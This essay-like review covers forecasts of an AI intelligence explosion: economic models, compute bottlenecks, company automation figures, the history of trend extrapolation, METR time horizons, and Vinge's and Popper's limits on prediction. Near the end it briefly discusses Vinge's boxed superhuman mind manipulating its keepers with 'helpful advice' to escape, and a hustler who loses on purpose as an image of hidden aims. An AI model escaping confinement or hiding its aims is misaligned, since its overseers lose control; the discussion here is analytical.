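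A crucial unknown is how well small experiments predict what will work at full size. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many. This doesn't ease the bottleneck if the fraction stays fixed, but AI systems might find ways to learn from ever smaller runs. Chan and colleagues note that some extrapolation from very small scales already works. But Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing to find and validate. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning computing budgets to groups of researchers and measuring how much each group discovers, which would be far more informative than another regression on four companies.

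Software progress could also speed up greatly before a bottleneck limits it. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson, a researcher who models AI progress, considers an elasticity of substitution between labour and computing of about 0.83, which makes them mild complements. In his formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. If the two inputs have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.71 lowers the limit to about sixfold, and an elasticity of zero allows no speed-up. Most people would still call a year of progress at 30 times the usual pace an explosion, even though the pace would not rise without limit and would slow as ideas became harder to find.

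Training data could run short too. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the present rate of progress. Developers have partly avoided this problem in mathematics and programming, where a model can generate its own attempts and learn from the ones that work. AI research has some of the same advantage, since an AI system can change a program and measure whether it runs faster. Biology mostly lacks this advantage because experimenters have to wait for cells to grow.

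### Tasks and training runs that resist acceleration

If AI systems could do nine tenths of the work of research instantly, but the remaining tenth took as long as before, research would go only ten times faster. Thorstad takes this argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, and uses it to show that a single bottleneck is enough to hold up the whole process.

The limit rises as automation spreads, though, from tenfold when a tenth of the work is left to a hundredfold when a hundredth is left. An explosion therefore depends on whether AI systems take over the remaining tasks fast enough. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and others in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research leads to an explosion despite such bottlenecks. But the result is theoretical, and nobody has data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they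 matter. Some certainly remain, since OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

Training runs also slow research down, because even a perfect researcher has to wait for one to finish. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reply that better algorithms have made training more efficient in the past, so runs and experiments could keep getting shorter. This is reasonable, but a company can use each efficiency gain only once, either to finish the same run sooner or to train a better model in the same time.

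Capability could not become infinite if each round of training had a minimum length. Ord proved that it would also stay finite if the rounds shrank towards zero slowly enough, however large each improvement was. He considers the default to be growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

That could still be extraordinarily fast. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each round of training improves software by 20 percent, the first round takes three months, and each later round takes 10 percent less time than the last. At the starting pace, software roughly doubles in a year. After about 28 months and 25 rounds, a round takes a week. If rounds can't get any shorter, progress settles into exponential growth, but at 52 rounds a year, software improves about 13,000-fold annually. This example relies on the doubtful assumption that a one-week training run on the same chips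 improves software as much as a three-month run did.

Ord's result also means that no finite record of past progress can establish that a vertical asymptote lies ahead, because that depends on how long later rounds take. If a measure of intelligence grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, a hyperbola fitted to the data would give a date for the asymptote. But if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure would never become infinite.

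### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines have general intelligence and may approach the human level. He objects to the growth that is supposed to follow. His target is a period of accelerating growth that continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he gives five reasons to doubt it. Two of them are the growing difficulty of research and the likelihood of bottlenecks. The others are as follows:

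- The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence. One famous model from 1960 extrapolated the growth of world population and had it becoming infinite in 2026.
- Growth runs into physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
- Intelligence grows much more slowly than the quantities behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing brought at best linear gains.

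The fifth reason partly depends on the choice of scale. Ord points out that the Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength, is logarithmic. Every hundred points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. It isn't clear which is the true rate of progress. Thorstad could fairly answer that anyone who prefers the faster-growing scale must still show that it is related to the ability to design AI.

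He also argues that the main philosophical defences of the hypothesis are too weak to overcome these doubts. Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. One objection is that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it is poor evidence about later generations. Another is that the comparison confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but didn't design computers.

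Bostrom's argument, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, has more detail. He divides the effort that goes into improving a system, which he calls optimization power, by the effort needed for each unit of improvement, which he calls recalcitrance:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

An explosion follows if effort rises while recalcitrance stays low. Bostrom gives five reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Thorstad accepts that three of them describe real improvements: refining the first computer copy of a brain, training a system on more knowledge, and running it on better hardware. But he sees no reason to think these would lead all the way to superintelligence. The other two are that a single clever insight might be enough, or that a system might cross a threshold of general reasoning and begin to improve itself quickly. Thorstad thinks these do little more than restate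 the hypothesis and express hope that it is true.

Bostrom derived hyperbolic growth by assuming that recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence. He based this on Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip capacity, and supposed that the effort behind it had been roughly constant. Thorstad correctly replies that the effort rose eighteenfold, but this correction alone makes little difference. Capacity rose about three-million-fold over the same period, so each unit of capacity still became much easier to add. The exponent in the growth equation falls from Bostrom's 2 to about 1.8, and growth is still hyperbolic.

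Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom depends on the claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing capacity. If a machine's ability to do research rises only with the logarithm of its capacity, the same equation gives growth slower than exponential, as Thorstad concludes, but if that ability rises in proportion to capacity, the equation gives explosive growth.

The newer models use the number of researchers instead of a measure of intelligence, which avoids part of this dispute and meets the fifth objection as far as research labour is concerned. But they don't show that the resulting machines would be vastly more intelligent than people. A thousandfold gain in efficiency is about ten doublings, and if each doubling adds only a fixed amount of ability, as Thorstad's examples suggest, ability may grow much less than efficiency does.

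The estimates of r bear most directly on the growing difficulty of research, because r already accounts for it. Central values of 1.2 to 1.9 suggest that a workforce growing with its own discoveries could overcome that difficulty. This is a better answer than any in Chalmers or Bostrom, but it is not decisive, because the intervals are wide and OpenAI's figures give a value of 0.96. Thorstad's objection about Turing also applies here. Ho and Whitfill measured r over a short period of unusually fast growth, and an explosion would require r to stay above 1 through many further doublings for which there are no data.

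The headline estimates leave out bottlenecks and physical limits, so objections based on either are unaffected. Whether the evidence is strong enough for such an extraordinary claim depends on how much is being claimed. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean years of progress compressed into months or less. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, so a tenfold speed-up that ended after a year or two would not refute his argument.

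### What the companies measure

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI systems do. Anthropic's index of the work that its model Claude leads rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index could share the models' blind spots, and no outsider has reproduced it. AI systems wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025.

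Neither number measures how much faster research is going. If the 26 percent were a share of working time, and AI systems did that part instantly without helping with anything else, research would be 1.35 times as fast. AI systems do help with the rest, so this isn't an upper limit, but it shows how automation can rise steeply while speed rises modestly. Anthropic itself found in September 2026 that AI had not caused a sustained twofold acceleration.

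Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing. Their model has two loops. In one, existing discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. In the other, better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which help to find still better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the output of new improvements by more than 1 percent through both loops together. Unlike the estimates of r, this test doesn't assume full automation, so it can be applied to the present.

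They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into a single scale. By their calculation, each additional point must make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more people and chips. From reported speed-ups among AI engineers, they estimate that the gain since the arrival of coding agents has been about 9 percent per point. Over ten points, productivity rises about 2.4-fold at 9 percent a point and fourfold at 15 percent. On these figures, AI is speeding up its own development, but not enough to sustain the acceleration by itself.

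Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and both percentages are very uncertain. They also say the return has been increasing recently, so their model doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The result is also compatible with an r above 1, since AI systems could cross the threshold once people no longer do an essential part of the work.

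A self-sustaining acceleration might also be narrow. AI systems could keep getting better at making training more efficient without improving as much at the tasks that matter to the rest of the economy. A company's internal measures would then show an explosion that was hard to see from outside. To find out whether such an acceleration is happening, Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Ord would also have them publish the time between rounds of training.

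(Parker Whitfill is an author of the estimates of r, the study of computing bottlenecks and this calculation, and Cheryl Wu of the last two. Their agreement or disagreement therefore carries less weight than it would among independent groups.)

### What AI researchers think

With so little data, it makes sense to ask the people who do the work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits.

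Twenty of the 25 said automated AI research was among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves. Most expected AI systems to become very good at programming first and then gradually take over research. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path of steady improvements from one to the other, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome.

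In sixteen interviews, people raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned computing as a constraint and five mentioned data, which roughly matches the economists' concerns. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the difficulty lay in judging ideas, because an AI system can produce any number of proposals but somebody has to recognise the few good ones, which even experts with decades of experience struggle to do.

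Participants from the companies explained the divide by saying they had watched one confident objection after another turn out to be wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards scepticism, and one said that raising such scenarios meant risking being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Companies also attract believers and have investors to impress. Any of these could produce the split whichever side was right, so the split is weak evidence about what will happen.

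The counts are not estimates of opinion in the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14 percent accepted. They recruited from their own contacts and from authors and workshop speakers on subjects such as self-improving AI, so people who never think about the question were unlikely to be included. One author identified the themes alone, and the team used Claude to sort the participants' positions for the charts. The interviews took place about a year before Anthropic's index reached 26 percent, and some participants may have changed their minds since.

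## When does extending a trend fail, and when does it work?

Extrapolation works as long as the cause of a trend persists. Critics give three reasons not to rely on it. Several curves can fit the same past data and then diverge. The forecast depends on which quantity the forecaster plots. And the cause of a trend may not last, since AI systems that do research might change it. These are good reasons for doubt, but a forecaster can't use them to estimate how large an error to expect. To find out, economists have checked the historical records of dozens of technologies.

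### One past, several futures

In November 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a hyperbola to them:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the population approaches infinity. The .87 corresponds to mid-November, though the margin of error was five and a half years either way. November 13 was also von Foerster's birthday, and the physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, interprets the choice of that exact day as a joke.

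The reasoning was serious, though. Crowding slows the growth of flies in a bottle because they compete for food, but people can cooperate and invent things, so a larger population might support itself better and grow even faster. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the population, growth follows Sandberg's equation with an exponent of 2. The fitted exponent was 2.01, and the 24 estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent.

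Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that they were hardly extrapolating, because doomsday lay only 4 percent beyond their last data point. That is true if the extrapolation is measured in years, but not if it is measured in doublings. On their curve, population had doubled about five times between the year 0 and 1958, and it would have to double infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years.

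The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates for the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 1994 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

For three decades, the forecast seemed too low. The systems scientist Umpleby reported in a 1987 *Science* note, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", that population was ahead of the forecast. The mathematician Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found it still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* says population fell behind the forecast around 1993, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence to the late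 1970s.

Separating the growth rate from the total resolves much of this disagreement. The formula implies a growth rate of 0.99 / (2026.87 − t), or about 1.6 percent in 1963. Actual growth peaked that year at about 2.3 percent. By 1980 the formula required 2.1 percent, but actual growth had dropped below 2 percent. The growth rate therefore fell below the curve in the 1970s, but the total had built up a lead and didn't fall below it until the 1990s, so anyone watching only the total would have noticed the change some twenty years late.

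The growth rate fell because people had fewer children, which IBTimes UK attributes to easier access to contraception, more education and paid work for women, and the move to cities. In von Foerster's loop, more people led to better technology, which led to more people. Technology kept improving, but richer and better-educated parents didn't use it to raise larger families, so the second half of the loop failed.

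The date has now passed, and the world has about 8.3 billion people. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) takes that figure from the UN's projections, and the demographer Chamie gives the same figure in *Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for July. A difference of 100 million is unremarkable because these are all estimates, not counts of the whole world at once.

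Even people who accept that a hyperbola is the right curve can't agree on the date of its singularity. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette estimated 2052, give or take ten years. Yakovenko points out that they had tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 on data up to 2000. All three years gave reasonable fits, because a small change in the exponent offset a ten-year shift in the date.

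The data also don't determine what comes after the hyperbola. *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* adds the kind of braking term that produces a logistic curve and gets a reasonable-looking fit. Yakovenko's own curve closely matches the record from 1700 to 2023, then peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The Census Bureau, using data on births, deaths and migration, projects 10 billion people in 2060 and a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092. The two forecasts agree about the past but differ by more than 4 billion people in the early 2060s.

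Here there is a way to choose between them, because demographers know a good deal about what drives population. About 60 million people now die each year, and the number will rise as populations age. Over 32 years that is something over 2 billion deaths. For the population to fall by 2.4 billion in that time, almost nobody could have a child, unless a catastrophe killed people in enormous numbers. Yakovenko's curve is an excellent fit and very probably a bad forecast. (Births are harder to foresee than deaths. In UDN's *科學家曾算出「世界末日」就在今天 人口爆炸預言徹底失準* (2026), which the Taiwanese news site published on doomsday itself, the demographer Peter McDonald warns that changes in fertility more than ten years ahead are very hard to predict.)

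AI forecasters have less to go on because the causes of progress are less well understood and the record is short. Li and colleagues asked how soon an observer could tell an intelligence explosion from steady exponential growth. They assumed an ideal observer who sees every improvement as it arrives, knows how fast improvements came at the start, and knows exactly how much each one would speed up the next if an explosion were under way. She only has to decide whether the speed-up is there.

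For small speed-ups, the number of improvements she needs is about

n = (12z²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is the amount each improvement adds to the logarithm of the arrival rate, and z is 1.645 if she accepts a 5 percent chance of error. Take the earlier worked example, in which r was 1.39, and suppose that each improvement makes software 10 percent better. Then ℓ is about 0.037 and n is about 29. Those 29 improvements would take about eleven months, by which time software would be 16 times better and the curve would have less than six months left before it became infinite. Real observers see product launches and test scores, so they would need longer.

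### The choice of quantity

*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) takes the kind of curve von Foerster fitted to population and applies it to estimates of world output from the year 1 to 1973. The curve reaches infinity on Saturday, 23 July 2005, 21 years before von Foerster's doomsday. The dates differ this much even though population and output are closely connected and both had grown along something like a hyperbola.

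Kurzweil's forecast depends even more heavily on what he plots. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that technological progress is exponential. He charts computing, communications and biotechnology, and finds that performance in each field doubles at regular intervals, typically every couple of years. He extends the lines to predict a singularity in 2045. As Bostrom notes, this singularity is more gradual than Vinge's. Technology in general keeps advancing faster, without a sudden runaway by a self-improving machine.

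The simplest of Bostrom's three criticisms is that the exponential trends might not last another four decades. A quantity that doubles every two years grows about a millionfold in forty years, and any of the many things that growth depends on could go wrong.

He also objects that Kurzweil picked fast-moving fields. Many technologies improve much more slowly, and a fair index of progress would include them too. Bostrom suggests using economic growth, which includes every innovation that raises productivity, weighted by its economic importance. The world economy has also grown roughly exponentially since the Industrial Revolution, but it has doubled only about every 20 years. At that rate, it grows fourfold in forty years rather than a millionfold.

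(Even this number depends on the period. Bostrom reports that world output grew by 3,700 percent in the twentieth century, which fits a doubling time of 19 years. He also says that at the pace of the last half century, the world of 2050 would be seven times richer than that of 2007, and this implies a doubling time of about 15 years.)

Kurzweil has a fair reply. When something becomes a million times cheaper, people don't put a million times as much effort into using it. They spend part of the savings on housing, meals and health care, where progress is slower, and those come to dominate the index. We can therefore learn little from economic growth about how fast computers improve. But we can learn a lot about how fast they are changing the rest of life, which matters because a singularity in Ulam's sense is a change in human affairs. The chart of computing becomes the right one to use only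 if computers can also take over most of the work where progress is slow, and people disagree about whether they can.

Bostrom's remaining criticism is that if progress is exponential, it must have been far slower in the past. Yet Vaclav Smil, a historian of technology, considers the 1880s the most inventive decade in history. The first public power stations, the steam turbine, the practical transformer, the alternating-current motor and the petrol-driven car all date from that decade, and much of twentieth-century life depended on them.

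Even a very mild version of Kurzweil's law, in which the pace of progress doubles once a decade, fits history badly. Between the 1880s and the 2000s, the pace would have doubled twelve times, to about 4,000 times its original speed. One day in the 2000s would then have brought more progress than the entire 1880s, which is absurd.

Smil's ranking is a judgement made with hindsight. We now know which inventions of the 1880s mattered, while some from the 2000s may not have had their full effect yet. That could shift the ranking by a few places, but it can't plausibly account for a factor of 4,000. A better defence of Kurzweil is that the exponential trend is in performance, such as calculations per second, and that a thousandfold gain in performance may yield only a few more inventions that change people's lives. This defends the charts but somewhat weakens the forecast, because it is also Thorstad's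 reason for expecting intelligence to grow much more slowly than computing power.

### When the cause changes

Growth has sped up abruptly before. Bostrom puts the human population at about 5 million when farming began 10,000 years ago and at 200 million in the year 1. During that time it doubled roughly every 1,500 years. Earlier growth must have been much slower. Even if the species had started 200,000 years ago with a single couple, it would have needed only 21 doublings to reach 5 million, or one every 9,000 years on average. Since the Industrial Revolution, the world economy has doubled about every 20 years. (In the farming era living standards changed little, so population is a tolerable stand-in for output.)

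Nobody could have predicted either transition from the earlier curve. Yakovenko's fits indicate how large the error would have been. The curve that best fits population over the 11,700 years before 1700 was already rising faster than exponentially, toward a singularity in the year 3130. A forecaster in 1700 who had good population figures and extended that curve to the present would have predicted about 0.8 billion people, a tenth of the real number. The pace of growth roughly quadrupled around 1700, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

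Believers in an intelligence explosion expect a third transition of this kind. If AI systems take over AI research from people, the cause of the old trend will be gone, so its slope will no longer be a guide to the future. Bostrom remarks that another transition like the first two could make the world economy several orders of magnitude larger by the end of the century. Two examples in 10,000 years show that such a change can happen, but they are weak evidence that another is due.

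A change in a trend's cause can just as easily slow the trend down, as happened with world population and the clock speed of computer processors. Clock speed rose exponentially for decades, until about 2004, when chips running at nearly 4 billion cycles a second became too hot to run much faster. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop chips ran at only about 6 billion. Meanwhile the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling, so a forecaster would have done well by extending that trend but very badly by extending the one in clock speed.

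Both kinds of break are possible in AI at the same time. Genewein and colleagues split the growth of effective computing, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, into three parts. Over the past decade, the computing that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, investment about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. The product is about 11-fold a year, which they round down to ten.

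Investment can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a budget of 10 billion dollars would reach 95 trillion in ten years, not far short of what the whole world now produces annually. If investment stopped growing, effective computing would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of 11-fold, and after five years it would be about a hundredth of what the old trend implied. An intelligence explosion would speed up algorithmic progress, but just to keep effective computing growing at the old pace with flat investment, AI researchers would have to raise the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to 7.5-fold. AI research could therefore accelerate greatly while the AI trend looked ordinary from outside.

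The blog post *1960* (Alexander, 2019) argues that the trend behind von Foerster's singularity was real, but that it ended when slower population growth cut off the supply of future researchers. Alexander suggests that AI could restart the trend, because money could then produce researchers directly, without population growth. He admits this is speculative, but he identifies the cause that would have to change for the trend to resume, which the curve alone does not show.

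This argument against cautious forecasts also applies to Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity. If the old trends can't be trusted after the arrival of AI systems that do research, neither can his date or any other that comes from extending a trend.

### How extrapolation has done in practice

Extending trends works fairly well for forecasting the cost of ordinary technologies. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) assembled yearly data on the cost and production of 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronic hardware and energy equipment. They then tested six proposed laws by hindcasting, which means they fitted each law to the data available in some past year, forecast the following years and compared the forecasts with what happened.

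Of the six, Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with a generalised Moore's law close behind. Under Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage every time the total number of units ever produced doubles. Under the generalised Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year.

Moore's law and Wright's law did about equally well because production tended to grow exponentially. If total production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls by about 7 percent a year, so both laws give the same forecast. They imply different causes, however, and their forecasts would differ if production stopped growing. The cost would then level off under Wright's law but keep falling under Moore's.

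The Second World War allowed a partial test because governments ordered weapons out of need, not because prices had fallen. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) found that production experience and the passage of time each accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs, so both laws seem to describe part of the cause.

Farmer and Lafond (2016) turned the simpler law into a forecast with honest error bars. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* they studied 53 technologies and treated the cost of each as a random walk with drift:

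y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is its average yearly change (negative if the cost is falling), and n is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K. The forecast for τ years ahead starts from today's y and adds μ for each year. Because it starts from the latest value rather than from a line fitted to all the data, a lucky year shifts the whole forecast.

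If the forecaster estimates μ from m past yearly changes, the variance of the forecast error is

K² (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from shocks over the next τ years. The second comes from not knowing μ exactly, since a small error in the slope causes a larger forecast error the further one extends the line. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back.

Suppose that a technology's cost has been falling by about 10 percent a year, that K is 0.15, and that there are 20 past changes to learn from. (These numbers are illustrative.) With today's cost set at 100, the forecasts are:

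| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range with about a two-thirds chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 78 to 106 |
| 10 | 37 | 21 to 66 |
| 20 | 14 | 5 to 35 |

The top of the twenty-year range is nearly seven times the bottom, but even the top is only about a third of today's cost, which could help someone decide whether to build a factory. Farmer and Lafond also worked out a version of the model in which part of each shock carries over into the next year. This version has wider ranges and matches the data better. When they divided each technology's forecast errors by the size the model predicted, the errors had roughly the same distribution across technologies and horizons. The model gave a good idea of how large forecast errors would be in general, though not of which forecasts would be wrong. Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* brings together a decade of work on models of this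 kind.

These results are biased towards successful technologies. People keep long records of technologies that survive and sell, and Farmer and Lafond concentrated on those that had clearly improved. A forecaster today doesn't know which technologies will belong to that group in thirty years.

The model also doesn't allow for a lasting change in μ. Its error bars are based on past shocks to the 53 technologies, none of which had been developed by a workforce of automated researchers. Even smaller changes can make forecasts inaccurate. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts of what energy technologies would cost in 2019. Statistical models did better than panels of experts, but nearly all the forecasts of both kinds underestimated progress. Meng and colleagues thought this was probably because policies and markets had transformed the energy industry in the meantime. Such a change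 is a trend break, in this case toward faster progress.

### A live test

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has produced the trend that AI forecasters now extend most often. Its researchers give AI models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. Models usually succeed at the short tasks and fail at the long ones. METR fits a curve to each model's success rate, and the model's time horizon is the task length at which that rate falls to 50 percent. A horizon of one hour means that the model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model spends on them.

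Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. Using a larger set of tasks, METR estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, and METR measured its horizon at about 12 hours. Doubling every seven months would have produced a horizon of about three hours by then, while doubling every 89 days would have produced one of about 15 hours.

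The six-year trend was off by a factor of four in less than a year. The newer trend came much closer, but this is only weak evidence that it forecasts well, because METR had fitted it to models from the same period and only the last few weeks were a real forecast. The measurements also have wide margins of error. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20 percent, or about a month of progress at the faster rate.

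The acceleration alone isn't evidence of an intelligence explosion. Companies were also spending much more on computing, and from 2024 they trained models to reason at length before answering, which helps with long tasks. A change like that could make the trend steeper once, whereas an explosion would make it keep getting steeper.

The measurements stop being reliable at the point where the difference would begin to show. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 and could report only that its horizon was at least 16 hours, because it considers higher values unreliable with its present tasks. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50 percent, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and it has few that take a person longer than a couple of working days. Once a model passes nearly all the tasks, METR has to extrapolate the fitted curve beyond the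 data, as it would for any horizon above 16 hours. Success or failure on a handful of tasks can then change the estimate by many hours.

Suppose the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and kept doubling every 89 days. By mid-October it would have been a little over 80 hours. If each doubling had instead taken 0.76 times as long as the one before, as in the earlier example, it would have been about 190 hours. To tell these two trends apart, METR would need tasks that take a skilled person between two and five working weeks, and somebody would have to pay skilled people to do them.

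## Can anything be foreseen about a world with machines smarter than people?

With longer tasks and more money, METR could tell an accelerating trend from a steady one. Two older arguments imply that better data help only up to a point. Vinge argued that people cannot model minds greater than their own, so they cannot foresee what happens once such minds exist. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that history depends on the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can know in advance what people will discover. Each argument rules out some forecasts, but fewer than it first appears to.

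### Vinge's wall

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge called the singularity a point "where our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had felt it first, because they try to describe in detail what technology may do. They had once set their wildest fantasies millions of years ahead, but now they met an "opaque wall across the future" quite close by. He didn't set out his reasoning in steps, but it comes to something like this:

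1. Once minds greater than ours exist, they will determine most of what happens.
2. To predict what a mind will do, a person has to model its thinking.
3. Nobody can model the thinking of a mind greater than their own.
4. So once such minds exist, people cannot predict what will happen.

Step 3 is close to true by definition. If an amateur could work out every move a chess champion would make, he could play the same moves and be a champion himself. Vinge said he meant more than speed. A dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years would probably not arrive at a single human insight, and he thought the gap between people and a "strongly superhuman" mind would be similar.

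Step 2 is the weak point, and Vinge's own essay contains a counterexample. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Two minutes for the masters would be nearly four years for the prisoner, who would sooner or later think of some "helpful advice" that would also set him free. Vinge confidently predicted the escape without being able to say what the advice would be.

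### Predicting the winner

Chess players make predictions of this kind all the time. A weak player often can't guess a much stronger opponent's next move but knows very well who will win. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. As the gap widens, the moves become harder to follow but the result becomes more certain, so greater intelligence can make some things easier to predict.

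To predict the result, the weaker player has to know what the stronger one is trying to do. This seems too obvious to mention, since chess players normally try to win. But suppose the stronger player is a hustler, who sometimes loses the first game on purpose to raise the stakes. An onlooker who thinks he is equally likely to be playing to win or to lose must give him a chance of 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01, which is exactly one half. The onlooker can be sure that the hustler will get the result he wants, but has no idea which result that is. (Knowing that he wants money would help. The first game would remain a toss-up, but he would probably be richer by the end of the evening.)

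The same applies to Vinge's prisoner, who escapes only if he wants to. People could predict a good deal about a superhuman machine if they had chosen its aims and knew that it had them. Without that knowledge, they could still expect it to take steps that are useful for almost any aim. A machine needs energy and computing power whether it aims to cure diseases or calculate the digits of pi. But people still couldn't predict what it would do with them, and it might not seek much of either if its aim were modest.

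In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson gathered comments from thirteen people in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, then opened a two-week debate on an email list. In that debate, the programmer Hal Finney (1998) suggested that people might be like ants beside superhuman machines and still predict some of their behaviour, as ants do with people without knowing anything about human aims. But ants have lived alongside people for a very long time, and people regularly drop crumbs. A long record of behaviour can make up for not knowing the aims behind it, but there would be no such record for the first superhuman machines.

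In his reply that September, Vinge put his claim more mildly, writing that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He said he enjoyed speculating about the world that would follow, though he usually admitted first that he had no business doing so. He ranked several scenarios by likelihood, putting a very fast takeoff in a network of many small devices first and no singularity at all second. Most of this ranking concerns how the singularity would arrive, so it doesn't contradict the idea of a wall. But "less understandable" is a matter of degree, so some prediction beyond the wall may still be possible.

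### Popper's argument

Popper was not thinking about superhuman machines. His target was historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws from which people can predict its course. His main example was Marx, who expected capitalism to break down and give way to socialism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument from Popper's preface in five steps, of which the first three matter most here:

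1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper concluded that there can be no science of history comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicism therefore fails.

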